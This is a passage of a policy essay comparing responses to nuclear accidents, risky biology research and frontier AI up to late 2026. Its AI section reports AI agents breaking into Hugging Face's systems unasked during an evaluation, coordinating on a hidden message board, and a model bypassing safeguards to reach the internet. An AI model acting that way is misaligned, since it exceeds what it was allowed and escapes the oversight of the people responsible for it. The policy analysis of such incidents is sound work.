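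American regulators and companies felt less need to change their rules after Chernobyl. They emphasised that the Soviet reactor had a very different design and that American plants had containment buildings. Public opinion did shift, and Walker and Wellock cite a May 1986 poll in which 78 per cent of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants. Internationally, operators copied the American response to Three Mile Island, and in 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators to exchange experience and review one another's plants.

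### Germany after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactor cores melted. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government suspended Germany's seven oldest reactors for three months. The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, passed a phase-out law on 30 June. The law permanently closed those seven and an eighth that was already out of service, and set closing dates for the remaining nine, the last in 2022.

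Germany was returning to an earlier policy. A 2002 law had banned new plants and limited the output of existing ones, so the last would have closed in about 2022. In late 2010 Merkel's coalition extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years. Fukushima led parliament to reverse the extension after only a few months and set a final closing date close to the one expected under the 2002 law.

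The German government was not responding to a newly discovered fault in its reactors either. Its reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima had been. An ethics commission that the government had appointed in March recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade because safer sources of energy were available. The Greens, who had campaigned against nuclear power for thirty years, had meanwhile won the leadership of Baden-Württemberg, a state that Merkel's party had governed since the 1950s.

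The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023, three and a half months late, because the government had kept them running through the winter after Russia cut gas supplies. The suspension had taken days and the law less than four months, but carrying out the law took nearly twelve years. The companies sued, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court largely upheld the law but found that they were owed some compensation. In 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion.

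### Japan after Fukushima

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan had joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires members to separate regulation from promotion, but the convention's review meetings had not brought about a real separation. In July 2012 an investigating commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "man-made" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company.

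Parliament had passed a law creating a new regulator the month before. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012, eighteen months after the accident, as a more independent body under the environment ministry. Its new standards, which took effect in July 2013, required stronger protection against earthquakes, tsunamis and loss of power at existing reactors as well as new ones. All of Japan's reactors had stopped by May 2012. Two restarted and ran until September 2013, but the others could not restart until the authority had approved them under the new rules. The first approved reactor restarted in August 2015.

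Japan's approach came close to safety-first governance of an industry that was already operating. Several companies closed old reactors because the safety upgrades would have cost too much, and Japan burned more fossil fuel in the meantime.

Japan later relaxed one of these reforms. The 2012 law limited a reactor to 40 years of operation, with a single extension of up to 20. In May 2023, after fuel prices had risen sharply, parliament allowed companies to exclude from this limit the years a reactor had been shut for safety reviews, so some could run more than 60 years after they started. It also gave the decision on operating periods to the ministry of economy and industry, which had housed the old regulator. The safety authority kept its power to inspect old reactors and refuse approval.

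### Why the responses differed

| Accident | Response | Time from accident to adoption | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO | 9 months | Training academy added in 1985 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | NRC rule on emergency plans | 17 months | Disputes over new licences through the 1980s |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | In force after 6 and 10 months |
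| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | In force in October 1996 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | German phase-out law | Under 4 months | Last plants closed in April 2023 |
| Fukushima, March 2011 | New Japanese regulator | 18 months | New standards in July 2013, one partly relaxed in 2023 |

A likely explanation for these differences is that people acted through whatever institution could respond to the fault they had identified. The severity of the accidents does not explain them, because Three Mile Island released very little radiation yet changed how American companies ran their plants more than Chernobyl did. After Three Mile Island, investigators blamed management and training, which the companies could improve without waiting for Congress. The companies also expected the NRC to require improvements if they held back. After Chernobyl, other countries complained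 mainly that nobody had warned them. No international regulator existed to inspect Soviet reactors, so governments wrote a treaty about warnings.

Public alarm after the Fukushima accident made action urgent in both Germany and Japan, but it did not determine what either government would do. The two countries had different options. Germany had a phase-out law that it had only just weakened, a strong anti-nuclear party, and coal, gas and renewable power to replace the reactors. Japan imported most of its fuel, and its government wanted to restart the plants. A more trustworthy regulator offered a way to do that.

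*Do we need disasters to adopt more environmental policies?* tests one part of this pattern statistically, using data on 34 industrial countries from 1980 to 2015. It compares the number of policies supporting renewable energy before and after Chernobyl, Fukushima and a smaller accident in 1999 at a Japanese nuclear fuel plant. Countries adopted more of these policies after an accident, and the effect faded after about seven years. That window is much longer than the few months in which INPO and the German law took shape. Support for research and for the spread of renewable technology also increased after the two Japanese accidents, but not after Chernobyl, when wind and solar power were much less developed. However, the study counts policies without measuring how strong they were, and three accidents are few to generalise from.

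## Risky biology since 1997

Since 1997 biologists and governments have tried to stop four kinds of work: human cloning, experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, heritable gene editing, and the creation of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). None of these efforts followed a proven disaster, unlike the responses to the reactor accidents. The first halt usually came within days or months, but lasting rules took years, if they came at all. In the United States, those rules mostly covered people who depended on government grants.

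### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult animal's cell. On 24 February President Bill Clinton asked a national ethics commission to report on cloning within 90 days, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). Eight days later he issued the *Memorandum on the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997). By then Senator Kit Bond had introduced a bill to make such a ban permanent, as BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997) reported.

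The order did not interrupt any research. Clinton acknowledged that the government was not paying for human cloning and said he wanted to "keep it that way", according to AP. NIH had been unable to fund the creation of embryos for research since 1994, but Seachrist reported in BioWorld that the older limits did not explicitly cover embryos created for implantation or apply to every federal agency. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, said the President wanted to reassure the public and give the commission "time to think things through", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Bans U.S. Funds for Human Cloning Research*. Later that year Clinton (1997) recalled that he had only urged private laboratories to follow the ban voluntarily.

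In June 1997 the commission recommended a law banning any attempt, publicly or privately funded, to create a child by cloning. Congress never passed such a law. The House approved bans in 2001 and 2003, but they would also have outlawed cloning embryos for medical research, and the Senate passed neither. Some states enacted their own bans, and the FDA maintains that nobody may attempt human cloning without its permission.

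Several European governments acted faster. In January 1998 the Council of Europe, an organisation that promotes human rights, opened for signature a binding protocol against cloning human beings. In Britain, a judge ruled on 15 November 2001 that the existing fertility law did not cover cloned embryos. Parliament responded with a very short Act that made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. The Act became law on 4 December, 19 days after the ruling. Ministers kept it narrow, so Parliament did not have to settle the argument over research at the same time.

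The United Nations failed to separate the question of cloning babies from that of cloning embryos for research. France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and all the member states supported that aim, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. But the United States and its allies wanted to ban cloning embryos for research as well. *UN committee approves declaration on human cloning* (Mayor, 2005) describes three years of deadlock. The UN's legal committee then gave up on a treaty and approved a declaration instead, which the General Assembly adopted on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

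The declaration called on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity, which let each government decide what kinds of cloning that covered. India said the text was not binding and left its policy unchanged, according to the United Nations' record of the debate. Belgium regretted that the vote had divided states that agreed on the need to prohibit reproductive cloning. Eight years after Dolly, governments had failed to agree on a treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly all of them opposed, because some insisted on a broader ban.

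Nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. The bans are probably only part of the reason, because cloning other mammals often fails or produces unhealthy offspring, and few people want to clone themselves.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is harmless, but a small share is disputed because it could make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. The dispute became public in late 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made bird flu viruses able to spread between mammals. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out the details.

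On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments discuss the risks. The discussion took longer than planned, and the pause lasted until January 2013. Even then they asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the work, including the United States, to wait. The pause covered new experiments but not the publication of existing results. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012 after the teams revised their papers, and journals had published both by the end of June.

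In March 2012 the American government adopted its first policy on research that could be misused, which covered 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two years later, several federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists who already had money for such work to stop voluntarily.

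NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, after 38 months, when the health department set up a panel to review risky proposals before funding them. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the system, claims that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also claims that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, during the pause. NIH officials have maintained that this work did not meet the definition used for the pause. The people who chose which projects to send for review worked for the agencies that wanted to fund them.

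In May 2024 the government published a broader policy, to take effect on 6 May 2025. COGR, an association of research universities, told its members they had to "act quickly" to identify affected projects. On 5 May 2025, one day before the deadline, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. The administration believed that a laboratory accident in Wuhan had probably caused the COVID-19 pandemic, though nobody has proved this. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff received the 2024 policy, describe it as "introduced, and then quickly rescinded".

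The replacement was due in early September 2025. Officials approved it on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and published it eight days later. Scientists whose projects NIH had suspended therefore spent over a year with no procedure for getting the suspensions lifted.

### The American policy of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It prohibits federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or resistant to treatment. Research that "could potentially result in" one of these outcomes can receive federal funding only after a new independent board has examined it.

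Applicants must state in writing whether their research falls into either category, and their institutions must certify the answer. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project falls into neither. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The rules come close to safety-first governance for grant holders, who must show that a risky project stays within the limits before it starts. They still depend heavily on applicants' honesty and competence, because applicants make the first judgement about their own work.

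The policy also replaces the old lists of regulated pathogens with researchers' judgment of the likely consequences. This closes a loophole for dangerous organisms that weren't listed, but it makes it harder to tell which research is covered, because researchers have to distinguish a "substantial risk" from a mere possibility and the policy gives no numbers for either. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will complicate matters, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts worry the limits will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

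The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such experiments, welcomes the change. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he writes that the policy would prohibit work like the bird flu experiments of 2011. He also notes that most of its seven categories had appeared in the Fink Report, which the National Academies published in 2004. Officials therefore had most of a workable definition for more than twenty years before they based a funding ban on it.

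In early October 2026, most of the new system did not yet exist. The independent board was due in mid-October, instructions from funding agencies in mid-November, and review committees at universities in January 2027. Until the agencies finish, the research NIH flagged in June 2025 remains suspended (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

The policy also imposes no requirements on most private research. An institution that receives any federal life-science funding must report risky work it funds from other sources. One that receives none is only strongly encouraged to follow the rules and warned that ignoring them could affect future funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties.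 A separate programme controls who may possess and use listed pathogens. According to the 2026 policy itself, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require new legislation. NIH's 1976 guidelines on genetic engineering had the same gap for private research, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

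### Heritable gene editing

Gene editing changes DNA at chosen places. A person who develops from an edited embryo can pass the change on to their children. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed on the proposed use. Chinese ministries had prohibited such pregnancies since 2003, but their rules carried no criminal penalties.

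On 25 November 2018 news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. He had told several American scientists about his plans. Some objected, but none of them alerted the public before the birth. China's science ministry ordered him to stop on 29 November, and his university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000.

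The court had to rely on a general law about medical licences because China had no specific crime of making edited babies. The legislature adopted one 25 months after He's announcement, in an amendment to the criminal law that took effect on 1 March 2021. The amendment makes implanting an edited or cloned human embryo punishable by up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The new crime concerns implantation, so scientists can still study edited embryos in the laboratory under other rules. A provision in the new Civil Code, in force from 1 January 2021, also requires medical research on human genes and embryos to obey the law and respect health, ethics and the public interest.

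In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries published a call in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Paul Berg, who had led the call for a pause on gene splicing in 1974, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing method. They suggested that governments pledge not to allow any edited pregnancies for perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, discussed the plan internationally for about two years and judged that its own society broadly agreed. Jennifer Doudna, who developed CRISPR with Charpentier, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium.

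Governments never adopted the proposal as an agreement. The five-year moratorium it suggested would have ended in 2024, and in May 2025 three professional and industry bodies in gene therapy called for a new one lasting ten years. National laws restrict heritable editing more than these proposals do. In 2020, Françoise Baylis, who signed the 2019 call, and three colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions.

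The United States indirectly bans heritable editing. Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's annual budget that stops the agency from considering any trial of it. Clinics may not start a trial until the FDA has considered it, so the ban also covers privately funded trials. But it lasts only as long as Congress keeps renewing the condition, and private interest is growing. In October 2025, the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

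### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but nature mostly uses only one. A mirror organism, which no one has yet made, would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and published a 299-page technical report in support. They thought making such bacteria would take at least a decade. They advised against creating any mirror bacteria, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures" (quoted by Common Dreams), unless strong evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked funders not to support the work.

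Some of the authors had once wanted to create mirror organisms, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a conference on the subject. Abandoning that goal was a relatively small sacrifice. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay on the warning, describes the field as minor and poorly funded, and a mirror bacterium would have few uses. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, had asked colleagues to postpone experiments that many of them were eager to do.

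Some scientists think the warning exaggerates the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one immunologist's complaint that the analysis paid too little attention to possible immune responses and to drugs that could help. Part of this disagreement may be impossible to settle safely, because nobody can observe how mirror bacteria behave in the wild without making them. But researchers can test how immune systems react to individual mirror molecules, which cannot multiply.

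Many institutions have supported the warning, but few have made binding rules. In February 2025, participants at a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a call for nobody to create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. *Danger in the mirror*, an article in The Biologist, reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in the same article, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning.

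The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommended a global forum to develop rules, and in September scientists met in Singapore to discuss them. No binding international ban exists. The strongest government measure so far is a footnote to the American policy of July 2026, issued 19 months after the warning. It classifies the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for federal funding.

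Any ban on creating living mirror cells will have to specify which earlier steps it covers. Chemists already make useful mirror molecules, and etelcalcetide, a drug given to dialysis patients, is built almost entirely from mirror-image amino acids. Scientists disagree about how far back to draw the line. The Straits Times article suggests increasing scrutiny as research moves closer to an organism that can reproduce. The UN's cloning talks failed over a similar choice between a narrow ban on the final step and a wide one on related research.

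There may also be less time to decide than the authors first thought. The UN's advisers found in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could bring mirror life considerably closer.

### Funders, criminal law and professional opinion

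| Halt | Who enforced it | How long it took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloning order, 1997 | Federal funders | 8 days from Clinton's request for a review | Congress never passed a general ban |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | The researchers themselves | About a month from the advisory board's request | Ended after a year |
| US pathogen pause, 2014 | Federal funders | About four months from the laboratory accidents | Ended after 38 months |
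| British cloning Act, 2001 | Criminal courts | 19 days from the court ruling | Parliament moved the ban into its main fertility law in 2008 |
| Chinese law on edited embryos | Criminal courts | 25 months from He's announcement to adoption | In force since March 2021 |
| Mirror life warning, 2024 | Professional opinion, joined by US funders in 2026 | 19 months from the warning to the funding ban | No binding international rule |

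Funders can move quickly because a president or an agency can change the terms of a grant without a vote in the legislature. Their successors can change them again just as easily. American rules on pathogen research changed direction several times between 2012 and 2026, and the government sometimes began replacing a policy while universities were still preparing for it. A funding ban also has little effect on a laboratory that does not want public money.

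Criminal law applies to everyone in a country, whoever pays for the work. It can pass quickly, as it did in Britain in 2001, but the British Act banned a single step that almost nobody defended. American cloning bills covered research that many patients and scientists wanted, and they failed. Criminal law also applies only within a country's borders, so a clinic can look for a country without a ban.

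Professional opinion can work fastest of all when a field is small. The 39 researchers who paused their bird flu work in 2012 included the leaders of both teams at the centre of the dispute, and their colleagues would have noticed a breach. Professional opinion did not restrain He Jiankui, who knew that most scientists opposed starting pregnancies with edited embryos and went ahead in secret. Disapproval can still influence people who work openly. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Scientists abroad condemned the plan, Russia's health ministry called it premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

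The governance of mirror life depends mainly on professional opinion for now. Building a mirror bacterium would probably take many specialists and a large budget, so it would be harder to do in secret than editing a few embryos. But no federal law specifically forbids an American laboratory without federal funding from trying.

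## Rules for advanced AI, 2021 to December 2026

In the United States, companies' own promises have restrained frontier AI, much as professional opinion restrains work on mirror life. The European Union instead proposed a law in April 2021, but parts of it will not apply until August 2028. The US government obtained voluntary commitments and issued an executive order in 2023, then revoked the order in January 2025. Companies and officials moved faster after AI agents broke into outside computer systems in July 2026, but nearly everything they agreed to in the next five months was voluntary.

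### Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. No accident prompted it, so the time it took has to be measured from the proposal. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as government scoring of citizens' behaviour, and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses in fields like hiring and policing. It contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products.

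OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and negotiators of the EU's AI Act then had to write rules for the models behind it. Late in the talks, France, Germany and Italy argued that self-regulation would be enough for such models. The European Parliament and the member states settled the text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A model is presumed to pose "systemic" risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

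| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

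The high-risk rules come closest to safety-first governance, because a company must show that its system meets the requirements before selling it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late, and the EU adopted the delay before the first deadline in August 2026. Legislators took over three years to pass the rules but less than nine months to postpone them. A postponement is milder than a repeal, but it extends the phase-in from three years to four, and the time from proposal to full effect to more than seven years.

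The Council of Europe, which had produced the cloning protocol of 1998, began work on an AI treaty in 2022 and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each government can choose how to apply this to private companies, and national security is exempt. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. But the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three from Council members, and it still did not have them a year later.

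### American promises, orders and state laws

On 21 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised the White House that they would have outside experts test their models before release and would guard the models against theft. The commitments carried no penalties, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues.

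President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release. Among other things, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to wait for permission. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

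The states then did most of the legislating. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. In September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, generally within fifteen days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois began with narrower laws, including one on discrimination by employers who use AI and another that forbids using AI to provide therapy.

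SB 53 relies on companies' own descriptions of themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety, points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept a separate policy. He worries that a company could technically comply with such a law by writing a document that has little to do with how the company operates.

Some in Congress wanted to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an order against state AI laws that December. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Republican and Democratic states kept legislating anyway.

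Company rules have also become weaker. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed that pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge had lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's order. Anthropic could make the change without a legislature's vote or a court's review.

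### From a break-in to an accord, July to September 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. Other companies, including Anthropic, disclosed similar but less severe incidents. Three weeks after the break-in, the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models took effect, on a date legislators had set two years earlier.

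That month, employees of AI companies also published a letter on slowing down. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, a more modest request than an immediate slowdown. He adds that many people grew more alarmed as details of the break-in emerged, because OpenAI had detected its agents' shared message board only after the attack.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It halted work again in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without authorization.

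Between those two pauses, on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the break-in, which had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, with motives just as bad, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

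Amodei argued that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they used it well. If the open letter of March 2023 counts as the first credible warning, the warning period lasted about 40 months. Some people had warned about advanced AI long before then, and counting their warnings would make the period longer.

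His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as banks do for some government supervisors. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

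*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the proposal within hours. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed, and the US government soon called it a hoax. Yet the government acted on parts of the same agenda that month. On 25 September, after a visit by China's president, it announced further talks with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

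Four days later Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six company heads: Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it left room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

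| Date in 2026 | Step | Weeks since the break-in | Weeks since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Break-in at Hugging Face ends | 0 | – |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its first pause | 5 | 5 |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | 9 | 4 |
| 25 September | US–China incident channel | 11 | 2 |
| 29 September | White House accord | 11 | Under 1 |
| 3 November | Congressional elections | 16 | 5 |
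| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | 20 | 4 |

The response therefore took eleven weeks if the accord counts as a new rule, but if only a binding American law counts, there had still been no response as of December.

People also agreed on the word "pacing" before they agreed on what it meant. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew how to implement it. He expected governments to try soon, and warned that policymakers would adopt a flawed method if nobody had worked out a better one.

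### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November, eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei published a more specific proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
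- Government agencies, or outside bodies that they license, would test models for dangers such as biological and cyber attacks and loss of human control.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-like access.
- A waiting period would separate the training of a significantly more capable model from its use in improving later ones.
- An agency would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

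The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At one end, companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. He suggests an initial legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished article hostile to his plan.

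For the last principle, Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies could use to make models more capable. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Parekh sees the power to block training as close to requiring a licence to train, and as the essay's most far-reaching idea. It would be fully safety-first governance, since a company could not go ahead until its safeguards matched what the model could do. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord goes that far.

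Anthropic also announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security work can still use it. The company had put off the main training of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident led to this.

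Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

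Anthropic had some evidence that its research was speeding up. It had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data and interview staff. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and its researchers thought help from AI explained much of the change, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

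A few hours later, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It proposes limits on how far AI can surpass people in intelligence. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and human abilities grew. Parekh notes that OpenAI gave government no role and proposed no waiting period or means of enforcement, whereas Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that can stop a training run.

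### Is two weeks enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is far too short. In September he compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström (2026) raises the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that Anthropic would lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of models, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then delay that loss by 84 days.

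By the same arithmetic, the proposed law would cause a much longer delay. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both totals are probably too high, because researchers would keep working with older models during each wait. But they show that the slowdown depends much more on Congress than on what Anthropic has promised.

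Amodei concedes that 14 days is short and says the period may grow. He argues, as quoted by Reece (2026) in *Today's AI safety posts*, that even a limited delay gives people more time to study a new model and prevents the tightest loop, in which that model immediately starts improving the next one. Reece, a technology blogger, finds this persuasive, but it answers a different worry from Häggström's. A short wait may stop a runaway loop inside one company without delaying the arrival of dangerous models by much.

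More fundamentally, Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to as well. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He promises to stop if he comes to believe otherwise.

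Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or how he would discover that he was wrong. He also thinks the American lead over China is larger than Amodei suggests, which weakens the worry about China. He wants Amodei to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would clarify whether Amodei objects to a pause only because rivals might continue, which a treaty might prevent, or because he believes AI development should continue in any case.

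### Who checks, and who controls the checkers?

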